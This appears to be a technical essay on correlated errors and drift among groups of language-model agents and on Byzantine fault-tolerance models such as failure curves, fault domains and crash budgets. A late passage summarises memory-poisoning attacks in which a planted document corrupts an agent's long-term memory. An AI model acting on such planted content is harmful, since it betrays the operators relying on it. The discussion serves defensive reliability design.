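A provider's update can make every agent built on its model worse on the same day. Agents that share a model may also fail together when nothing has changed, because they tend to get the same tasks wrong. Castro and Liskov warned that replication does little against strongly correlated failures, and several studies have measured how strongly language models' errors are correlated.

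### Ten agents with the information of 1.4

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had language models bet on the answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, started with $100 each and traded for three rounds. Each agent saw the current price, the market's estimate of the probability that an answer was right, and bought shares in its preferred answer only if its own confidence was higher than that estimate.

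The market's answer was right 67.6 percent of the time, while a single agent was right 70.2 percent of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the market was not clearly worse than one agent, but it was no better. The trading rule may be partly responsible, since the agents were nearly always 90 to 100 percent confident. When agents debated instead of trading, they were right 74 percent of the time, even with one malicious agent among the ten.

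A group usually does better than its members because their separate mistakes cancel out. Error correlation measures how much more often two agents fail together than if their failures were independent. It is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents that always fail on the same questions. It averaged 0.70 in the market. In separate runs of four small models without a market, it averaged 0.68 between two runs of the same model.

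Begin and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent agents. If each agent's error has variance v and every pair has correlation r, the average error of n agents has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

Independent agents would reach the same variance with a group of only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For ten agents and a correlation of 0.68, this is 10 ÷ 7.12, or about 1.4. Adding agents barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ r, or about 1.5. Consistent with the formula, accuracy in the experiment stayed between 66 and 70 percent for markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents.

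| Pair of agents | Error correlation | Effective number in a group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Both Mistral | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Both GLM-4 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Both Qwen2.5 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| Both Llama | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Two different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |

Part of the correlation appears to come from preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favor responses people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model from just before and just after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion.

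They also tried to lower the correlation without changing the model. Giving the ten agents different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, reduced it from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Sampling each answer more randomly also reduced it, but extreme settings made the agents less accurate.

All of this evidence comes from small models answering two-choice questions. Questions about popular misconceptions may also exaggerate the correlation, because the models' similar training texts will contain the same misconceptions.

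### Different models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly through their published answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced 33 percent. In another set of 349 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

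This matters for voting because faulty agents do less damage if they disagree with one another. Three agents that give three different wrong answers are easy to outvote, while three that give the same one are already close to a majority in a group of seven. (In a vote to approve or reject a payment, there is only one wrong answer, so agents that err always agree.)

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An operator who buys models from two suppliers may therefore get less variety than expected.

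Similar mistakes also weaken supervision. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another, the grader marked shared mistakes as correct. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. An operator who measures drift with a model related to the agents may miss errors that the model shares with them.

Different models' forecasts of real events are also highly correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

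These figures are not comparable with the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found across models. Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Every model's error therefore includes the same outcome, and two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors. The human figures come from other research and may not include a shared outcome in this way. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a more telling similarity.

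### Ten agents and a fault bound of three

Ten agents can tolerate three faults, because 10 = 3 × 3 + 1. Suppose that each agent has a 10 percent chance of being faulty in any epoch. If the faults are independent, the chance that exactly j agents are faulty is

P(j) = C(10, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ʲ

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j agents from ten. Adding the results for zero to three faulty agents gives 98.7 percent, so the group exceeds its bound in about 1.3 percent of epochs.

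The beta-binomial model is a standard way to add correlation. It gives each epoch its own fault probability q, which applies to all ten agents. In most epochs q is close to zero, but in a few it is high. For a given q the agents fail independently, and they are correlated only because they all face the same q. The values of q follow a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b:

average of q = a ÷ (a + b)

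error correlation = 1 ÷ (a + b + 1)

A correlation of 0.5 requires a + b = 1, and an average of 10 percent then requires a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The chance that no agent is faulty is

P(0) = (0.9 ÷ 1) × (1.9 ÷ 2) × (2.9 ÷ 3) × … × (9.9 ÷ 10) = 0.740

and each further value follows from the one before:

P(j + 1) = P(j) × (10 − j) ÷ (j + 1) × (0.1 + j) ÷ (9.9 − j)

| Faulty agents | Independent faults | Correlation of 0.5 |
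|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 11.4% |

With correlated faults, the number of faulty agents exceeds the group's bound in about 11 percent of epochs, slightly more often than any given agent is faulty. But all ten agents are healthy in 74 percent of epochs, about twice as often as with independent faults, so the group may look more reliable than it is.

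Wrong decisions are less common than that, because a simple majority vote fails only if at least six agents are faulty. This happens in about 7 percent of epochs with a correlation of 0.5, compared with about 0.015 percent with independent faults. Voting therefore still helps a little, but far less than it would if faults were independent.

Even a weak correlation has a large effect:

| Error correlation | Chance that four or more of ten are faulty |
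|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% |
| 0.05 | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | 5.8% |
| 0.3 | 10.2% |
| 0.4 | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% |
| 0.68 | 11.3% |
| 1 | 10% |

The chance of exceeding the bound stops rising at very high correlations because the same number of faults is concentrated in fewer epochs. Mixing models therefore helps little. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 within a model and 0.40 between models. Lowering the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40 raises the effective number of agents by half, but reduces the chance of exceeding the bound only from 11.3 to 11.1 percent. Adding agents doesn't help either. In a very large group that can tolerate faults in a third of its members, independent faults would practically never exceed the bound, but faults with a correlation of 0.5 would still exceed it in about 12 percent of epochs.

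How often the group exceeds its bound also depends on the pattern of failures, which a single correlation does not determine. Suppose that in half of all epochs the ten agents are either all faulty or all healthy, and in the other half they fail independently. Each agent is still faulty 10 percent of the time and each pair still has a correlation of 0.5, but the group exceeds its bound in only 5.6 percent of epochs. An operator who knows nothing about the pattern can conclude only that the group exceeds its bound in at most 25 percent of epochs. If four or more agents were faulty more often than that, the average number of faulty agents would be above one, but a 10 percent fault rate among ten agents makes the average exactly one.

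*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes having groups of models approve changes to computer infrastructure, treats the correlation between models of one family as potentially high unless test data support a lower figure. This is a sensible default. The paper also states that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures, but the proofs do not require independence. It is needed only when someone uses the 1.3 percent figure to argue that f = 3 is enough.

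### Shared difficulty

Engineers met the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system without discussing the work with one another. The experimenters ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted version.

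Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different result when the computer rounds. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a common teacher cannot explain all the joint failures. Knight and Leveson caution that their result concerns one small problem, and that using more versions might still make a system reliable enough.

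Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written separately could fail together. Let h be the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on a particular input. For two programs chosen at random, the chance that both fail on it is h², so over all inputs

chance that both fail = (average of h)² + variance of h

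The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers did not influence one another. The beta-binomial calculation for the ten agents is a special case of this model, with q in place of h.

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version of a program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. When some inputs are harder than others, to a plausible degree, reaching that rate takes 17 versions. If more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

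Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in the method because language models have reduced the cost of producing extra versions. Versions from one model are likely to be less independent than the students' programs were. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons why models trained on the same data might all fail on one case. If the failure depends on random choices during training, retraining may produce a model that gets the case right. But if the data contain no examples of that kind of case, every run may fail, and only new data can help. A group of payment agents built on one model could likewise all approve a new type of fraud that was absent from its training data, however many copies vote.

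### Correlation and the choice of baseline

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue that measured correlations depend heavily on what the analyst expects from independent models. They reanalyzed the two sets of multiple-choice answers that Kim and colleagues had used. When their baseline accounted for each question's difficulty as well as each model's ability, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

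Jo and colleagues also found that the result depends on which models the analyst includes. When they studied only OpenAI's models, the models did not appear correlated, but a correlation emerged as they added models from other companies. An analyst who includes only similar models cannot distinguish a question that is hard for every model from one that only this family gets wrong. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation. They still conclude that some of the similarity in the larger data set is real, because its models cluster by developer rather than by the subjects they are good at.

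However, correlated failures can exceed a fault bound even when task difficulty explains all of the correlation. Suppose that one task in eight is hard, that each of ten agents independently fails 80 percent of the hard tasks, and that none ever fails an easy one. Each agent then fails 10 percent of all tasks, and an analyst who allows for difficulty would correctly find no remaining correlation. Yet four or more agents fail on practically every hard task, so the group exceeds its bound of three failures on about 12.5 percent of tasks. Knight and Leveson likewise held that the reason their programs failed together doesn't matter to someone who has to use them.

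The objection matters more when an operator wants to reduce the correlation, because replacing some of the agents with ones built on a different model helps little if the task is hard for every model. Begin and colleagues used the same questions for both comparisons, so the gap between 0.68 and 0.40 suggests that sharing a model adds some correlation beyond that caused by shared difficulty. The objection is also a reason not to rely on a correlation measured on another test. A group's correlation on questions about misconceptions is a poor predictor of its correlation on payments, where the hard cases are different.

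### A common shift that a median cannot remove

Correlated faults are visible if somebody can count them, but a small shift that affects every agent equally may never appear in a count. Suppose the seven payment agents each score a payment's risk from 0 to 100, and the group rejects the payment if the median is 50 or more.

| State of the agents | Scores | Median | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | 52, 54, 55, 56, 57, 59, 61 | 56 | Reject |
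| Three agents score 40 lower | 12, 14, 15, 56, 57, 59, 61 | 56 | Reject |
| All seven score 8 lower | 44, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 53 | 48 | Approve |

The median is robust to a few large errors. If three agents dropped by 40 points, no matter which three, the median would still be at least 52 because the other four scores would be unchanged. But if every agent's score shifts by the same amount, so does the median.

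Comparing the agents with one another does not reveal the drift. In the last row, the highest and lowest scores are still 9 points apart, and each agent is as far from the median as before. If the tolerance is 10 points, none of the agents is faulty, so the group is within the limit of f = 2 and the proofs apply, yet it approves a payment that it would once have rejected. If the tolerance is 5 points, all seven agents are faulty, which exceeds the limit, so the proofs no longer apply.

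The models in Spiro's study had a bias of this kind, although drift did not cause it. All three gave forecasts that were too high on average, so taking the median would not have removed the error. To detect a common shift, the operator again needs a fixed reference, such as the agents' original scores for a set of old payments.

### From errors at one time to drift over time

The studies by Begin, Kim and Spiro measure errors at a single point in time. They show that models tend to get the same questions wrong, but not that agents built on them drift together. Two copies of a model could begin with the same weaknesses and drift apart as they store different memories, or begin with few errors and acquire the same bad habit from similar work. For a single vote, the calculation for ten agents applies directly, with "wrong about this payment" in place of "faulty in this epoch". Applying it to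 drift requires a correlation that these studies don't measure.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues did measure change over time. Besides the agents with firmly opposed views, they tested groups of ten agents with milder, more varied opinions on electric car subsidies. The agents answered the same questionnaire in each of 20 rounds and could see their own recent answers. In a control condition, they had no contact with one another. The table gives the standard deviation of each group's final opinions, which were scored from −1 to 1. Every group started with a standard deviation of 0.47.

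| Model | Final spread without contact | Final spread with discussion |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

With five of the six models, the agents became more alike without communicating. The claude-opus-5 agents lost most of their differences this way, and discussion had almost no further effect. Agents that share a model may therefore drift toward a common resting level even if the operator keeps them apart and gives them separate memories and different starting points. However, the gpt-4.1 agents moved further apart, so sharing a model does not always make agents more alike.

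This still does not measure correlated faults, because the agents were expressing opinions the experimenters had assigned to them, and no opinion counted as an error. The spread also does not show where a group ended up, and neither the spread nor the median shows whether the group settled on a sound view or a bad one.

Longer simulations suggest that a group's survival can depend on the model its agents run on. In *Emergence World* (2026), Akkil, Kokku and colleagues put groups of ten agents in simulated towns for 15 days, where the agents had to maintain their energy and could vote to remove one another. All ten agents survived in the towns running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, while none survived in those running on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. Three survived in a town that mixed the four models.

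These all-or-nothing results do not establish strong correlation, because agents that each had an independent 99 percent chance of survival would usually all survive too. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of interaction, because the agents fought, traded and voted with one another.

An operator who already counts the agents past the tolerance in each epoch can also use that record to estimate the correlation of their drift. For n agents that are each faulty with probability p, the variance of this count is

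n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For the ten agents in the example, the variance is 0.9 if their faults are independent and 4.95 if the correlation is 0.5. Most of the difference comes from rare epochs in which many agents fail at once. Even with a correlation of 0.5, an operator who counted faulty agents in 12 separate weeks would have about a 23 percent chance of never seeing more than three, and might wrongly conclude that the bound was safe.

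## Fault models that could replace or supplement the fixed bound

A group of agents with correlated faults can exceed its fault bound far more often than one would expect from the agents' individual failure rates. The bound, f, does not reflect this correlation because it is a single number that counts every fault alike. Other fault models also describe when nodes are likely to fail, which ones fail together, or how badly they misbehave.

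### Failure curves

Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, propose designing protocols around each machine's measured chance of failure instead of a fixed f. They describe each machine by a failure curve, which shows how that chance changes over time. A disk, for example, is more likely to fail when it is new or worn out than in between. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Frank, Lomeli and colleagues sketch a curve with peaks at software updates, restarts and reconfigurations. They also cite cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice, for which the eviction rate was below 5 percent between 4 p.m. and 4 a.m. but 60 percent between 4 a.m. and noon.

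Frank and colleagues first calculate how reliable existing protocols are. One of these is PBFT, the protocol behind Castro and Liskov's file system. To keep the arithmetic simple, they replace the curves with a constant 1 percent chance that each machine is faulty, and they assume that machines fail independently. A group of four tolerates one fault, so it works if no machine or one machine is faulty:

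0.99⁴ + 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ = 0.9606 + 0.0388 = 0.9994

The guarantee therefore holds with 99.94 percent probability. The same method also shows a difference between safety and liveness that f does not capture. A group is safe if its correct members never reach conflicting decisions, and live if they keep reaching decisions.

| Machines | f | Matching votes needed | Safe | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
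| 4 | 1 | 3 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 99.9990% | 99.90% |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 99.99993% | 99.995% |

A fifth machine helps prevent conflicting decisions, even though by the usual rule five machines tolerate no more faults than four. Any two sets of four machines out of five share at least three, so two faulty machines can stop the group from deciding but can't make it reach conflicting decisions. Five machines are therefore less likely to reach conflicting decisions than seven, though they stall more often. That might suit the payment agents, because a stalled payment is easier for a person to sort out than one the group has both approved and rejected.

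For a drifting agent, the curve would give the chance that it is past the tolerance at a given time after its last reset. A stochastic drift model could supply the curve, or the operator could measure it on test copies. Suppose the chance is zero on the day of a reset and rises by two percentage points a day, to 12 percent on the seventh day. If the operator resets all seven agents on the same day each week, the chance that three or more are faulty climbs to 4.2 percent by the last day and averages 1.3 percent over the week. If the operator resets one agent a day, the chance of three or more faulty agents is 0.5 percent every day. The average agent is faulty 6 percent of the time under both schedules, so a single failure rate would not show the benefit of staggering the resets.

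The method depends on accurate curves. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that pessimistic curves reduce performance and optimistic ones may cause a system to fail in use. Data centers can measure disk failures across large fleets for years, but an operator with seven agents sees few failures. The old curve can also become obsolete after a new model version or a routine change like the one that spread Anthropic's routing fault.

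Frank and colleagues also say that modeling correlated failures "remains an open challenge". This is the most serious difficulty for agents. Suppose seven machines each have an independent 1 percent chance of being faulty. The chance that more than f = 2 of them are faulty is then 0.003 percent. If a shared event also makes all seven faulty in one epoch in a thousand, that chance rises to about 0.1 percent, roughly 30 times as high, while each machine's failure rate rises only from 1 to 1.1 percent.

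Even a good estimate of the protocol's reliability is not enough to determine how reliable the whole application is, because a group can be live by the table's definition and still recover too slowly for its users.

### Fault domains

A fault model can represent failures with a common cause, without using probabilities, by listing the sets of nodes that may fail together. Tseng and Vaidya (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus under a Generalized Fault Model*, call this list a fault domain. One of their examples has four nodes and the fault domain {1}, {2}, {3, 4}. In this model, nodes 3 and 4 can fail together, perhaps because their failures are linked, but nodes 1 and 3 cannot. The ordinary fault bound is the special case in which the list contains every set of f nodes.

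The rule n ≥ 3f + 1 has a more general form. According to *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019), which credits the result to Malkhi and Reiter, a suitable system of voting sets exists if and only if no three sets on the list together cover all the nodes.

Suppose the operator of the seven payment agents uses four base models and four summarizers, and expects at most one model or one summarizer to go wrong in any epoch. The numbers in the table identify the agents.

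| | Summarizer P | Summarizer Q | Summarizer R | Summarizer S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Model B | 4 | 5 | | |
| Model C | | | 6 | |
| Model D | | | | 7 |

The fault domain consists of the rows and the columns. Covering agent 7 takes either row D or column S, and any two of the remaining sets contain at most five of the other six agents. Therefore no three sets cover all seven agents, and a protocol exists. The protocol accepts a decision when all the agents outside some row or column agree. If model A fails, agents 4, 5, 6 and 7 can still decide, although three agents are faulty and the ordinary bound for seven agents is two faults.

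This weakens protection elsewhere. The ordinary bound covers any two agents, including pairs with nothing in common. No protocol for seven agents could handle both the case where agents 1, 2 and 3 are lost and the case where any pair is lost, because {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 7} together cover the whole group.

Now suppose the operator saves money by moving agents 4 and 5 to summarizer R. Column R then contains agents 3, 4, 5 and 6, and together with rows A and D it covers all seven agents. Agents 1, 2 and 7 are all the agents outside column R, so their agreement counts as a decision. So does agreement among agents 4, 5, 6 and 7, which are all the agents outside row A. Only agent 7 belongs to both groups, so if it is faulty, it can help one group approve a payment and the other reject it.

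A better protocol can't fix this if the agents exchange only ordinary messages. The seven agents now amount to three generals: agents 1 and 2, agents 3 to 6, and agent 7. All the agents in any one group may be faulty together, and Lamport and colleagues proved that three generals exchanging such messages cannot cope with one traitor. If all seven agents share one summarizer, the list includes the full set of seven, and even unforgeable signatures don't help, because every agent may be faulty.

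Fault domains can also improve how agents combine scores. In Tseng and Vaidya's algorithm, each node sorts the values it receives and discards the lowest ones as long as a single set on the list contains all their senders. It does the same with the highest values and averages the rest. If the three agents on model A gave the lowest risk scores for a payment, the others would discard all three. An algorithm built for f = 2 would discard two and include the third in the average.

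*Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (Senn and Cachin, 2025) builds fault domains from attributes such as operating system and location, with one node for each combination. Four operating systems and seven locations make 28 nodes, and the ordinary rule tolerates any nine faulty nodes. A node whose fault assumption treats the operating system as the best predictor of failure can tolerate ten, if they are all seven nodes on one system and one node on each of the other three. Each node can have its own assumption, but the guarantee holds for that node only if its assumption is correct.

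Senn and Cachin consider only attributes with at least four values, because attributes with fewer values don't add to the failures their fault model can describe. A system whose agents are divided among three base models, any of which might fail, therefore cannot survive the loss of even one, because the three groups together include every agent.

The list's accuracy depends on how well the operator knows what the agents share. Kim and colleagues found two models that made nearly identical mistakes, but a list based on company names would have put them in separate sets. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* addresses this by using measured correlations between agents to choose which ones vote. This can reveal an unknown link, but it requires the operator to rely on estimates again.

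### Separate budgets for different faults

Most protocols assume either that nodes only crash or that any fault may be malicious. Frank and colleagues argue that real machines mostly crash and only occasionally fail in worse ways. At Google, about 0.01 percent of processors silently compute wrong results, compared with an annual rate of 4 percent for ordinary server faults. A protocol with a mixed budget counts the kinds of fault separately, so it doesn't have to treat every crash as malicious.

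*Beyond Leaderless* (Abraham, Alpturer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a mobile adversary. Its protocol runs on n = 3f + 1 nodes, and the adversary has a total budget of f and a smaller crash budget of c. Corrupting a node gives the adversary its secrets and permanent control of it, and permanently uses one unit of the total budget. Crashing a node uses one unit of each budget. A crashed node sends nothing but keeps its state and secrets. When the adversary lets it resume, both units return after a delay of Δ, the maximum message delay once the network is working normally.

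With seven nodes, f = 2 and c = 1, the adversary could corrupt one node permanently and crash the other six one after another. The correct nodes would still never finalize conflicting decisions.

Moving crashes can still stop a group from reaching decisions. In many protocols, one node, the leader, proposes each decision, and an adversary that knows who leads next can interrupt every leader in turn. Abraham and colleagues therefore give each round c + 1 leaders and reveal their random order of priority only after the nodes have voted. With two leaders and one crash, at least one leader finishes sending its proposal, and that leader has at least an even chance of ranking first. If both leaders are honest at the start and messages arrive on time, the round succeeds with probability at least one half, so the group needs at most two rounds on average.

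Drift fits neither of these budgets. A drifting agent keeps voting and writing notes, so it hasn't crashed, but a reset may restore it, so the fault isn't necessarily permanent. Crashes are easier to tolerate than corruptions because a crashed node can't send false messages. A separate budget for drifting agents would therefore require specifying exactly what they can still do wrong.

For drift, the most promising restriction is that the agent gives every peer the same answer, which ordinary software can enforce by copying its vote to all of them. This would reduce the number of agents needed. Under the formula that Bonomi and colleagues report for approximate agreement, n > 3a + 2s + b, seven agents could tolerate one fully Byzantine fault (a), one drifting agent that treats all its peers alike (s), and one fault obvious to everyone (b). Tolerating three fully Byzantine faults would require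 ten agents.

The budget would also need a rule for when a reset agent stops counting as faulty. A crashed node resumes with a sound state, so it can stop counting as faulty after one message delay. A reset agent should count as faulty until it has passed its checks and nothing it wrote while drifting can still influence other agents. If they keep its notes indefinitely, the budget has to treat the drift as permanent.

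The operator would still have to justify the size of the drift budget, since one bad update could exhaust it.

### The Byzantine label in work on language-model agents

Some research on language-model agents uses "Byzantine" for ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* applies the term to any agent that sends unreliable information in some round. That includes agents that follow the protocol but make errors, which the paper calls "temporary" Byzantine agents because discussion may correct them. In its main test, the three Byzantine agents out of seven were one attacker and two weaker models that followed the protocol.

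This broad definition causes no trouble in a proof that allows faulty nodes to do anything, but it can mislead in an experiment, because a group that tolerates honest mistakes may not tolerate a deliberate attack. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, for example, groups kept working with six malicious nodes out of seven. The paper paired strong models with weaker ones, such as GPT-4o-mini with GPT-3.5-turbo, and used ten questions per task that weaker models tend to get wrong. Yet on the mathematics problems, between 63 and 71 percent of the agents' answers were right before they had exchanged any messages. If all six malicious nodes had answered wrongly, at most 14 percent could have been right, so more than half of the "malicious" answers must have been correct.

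The groups were less dependable on safety questions, where their accuracy ranged from 10 to 90 percent depending on the network's layout. The same paper proposes a voting method that gives more weight to confident agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested this method against an attacker that always claimed full confidence, and compared it with its own method, in which each agent rates its peers' answers for itself. On common-sense questions in a fully connected group, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69 to 14 percent with confidence-weighted voting and stayed at about 70 percent with the rival method. Although this comparison comes from the rival method's developers, it shows how much the result depends on what the faulty agents do.

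*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* concludes that classical guarantees are "inapplicable to LLM-based agent networks". It argues that agents' outputs are random, their reasoning is opaque, they go bad gradually, and the number of compromised agents can change. It also says Jo and Park proved that such agents need new verification methods, which no classical protocol provides.

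Jo and Park's *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which some agents write answers and others score them, but it does not contain such a proof or any other theorem. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, a kind of average that a minority of extreme values cannot dominate. Jo and Park classify every agent as honest or Byzantine and assume an honest majority, so they also rely on a fixed bound. In their test with eight honest evaluators, the system kept choosing an honest agent's answer when there were up to six Byzantine evaluators, but chose the Byzantine agent's answer when there were seven.

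Without the proof, the survey's argument is only partly convincing. Gradual onset makes no difference to a theorem that lets any f nodes do anything, and classical protocols don't have to detect which nodes are faulty. The mobile adversary model already allows the set of faulty nodes to change, but it limits their number, so spreading faults are a problem, as the survey argues. Randomness is also a problem, because two correct agents may answer the same question differently.

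*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) shows that agents can struggle to agree even when none is faulty. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of the starting numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. Of 600 runs, 41.6 percent ended in valid agreement, and most of the others ran out of time. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller in 15.8 percent. Telling the larger model that malicious agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent, although there were none. Adding one malicious agent to eight honest ones sharply reduced agreement.

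Both models were small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may do much better. The agents were also trying to reach agreement by conversation, whereas Castro and Liskov's replicas run a program that counts votes and decides when there are enough. An operator can do the same with agents by letting the models choose how to vote and leaving the rest of the protocol to ordinary software.

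### The case for the worst case

An operator who uses the worst-case model doesn't need to know how likely each fault is or what a faulty agent will do. This is a considerable advantage, given how little anyone has measured about drift in deployed agents.

The fixed bound matters most if somebody is steering the drift. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes how a planted document that an agent finds in a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and change its behavior weeks later. The survey cites one attack that planted memories using only queries to the agent, with a success rate of 98.2 percent. A failure curve measured in normal use gives no protection against such an attacker, who can choose which agents to attack and when. If agents are easiest to mislead just before a reset, an attacker who knows the reset schedule can wait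 until then.

Fitted models are also least reliable for rare events that affect many nodes at once. In the earlier example of ten agents, correlation alone raised the chance of exceeding the bound from 1.3 to 11.4 percent. The effect could be much worse for a protocol whose safety depends on independence.

An example from Frank and colleagues shows the danger of assuming that machines fail independently. Before a group of 100 machines replaces its leader, PBFT can require requests from 34 of them, so that at least one comes from a correct machine. Frank and colleagues call this "overkill", because if each machine independently has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, five machines chosen at random will all be faulty only once in ten billion times. But if a bad update makes 33 machines faulty in one epoch in a thousand, five random machines will all be faulty about three times in a million,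 roughly 30,000 times as often, while any set of 34 will still include a correct machine.

The reply is that choosing f already required an estimate. Frank and colleagues argue that any machine can fail, so the number of faults can always exceed f, and no protocol offers more than a probabilistic guarantee. An operator who sets f = 2 because there are seven agents has assumed that three will not be faulty at the same time. How reasonable that assumption is depends on the failure rate, which f doesn't specify. The table assumes independent faults.

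| Chance that each agent is faulty | Chance that three or more of seven are faulty |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 14.8% |

The protocol and the proof are the same in every row. An estimate is also needed when the faults come from attackers, because nothing in the theorem prevents them from corrupting a third agent.

If the operator misjudges the failure rate, a worst-case protocol still withstands any two faults, and the operator is wrong only about how often a third occurs. But the same mistake can lead to conflicting decisions, even when few agents are faulty, if the protocol uses smaller voting sets because the estimated failure rate is low. An operator can avoid that risk by keeping the worst-case protocol and using failure curves and fault domains only to judge whether its f is large enough.
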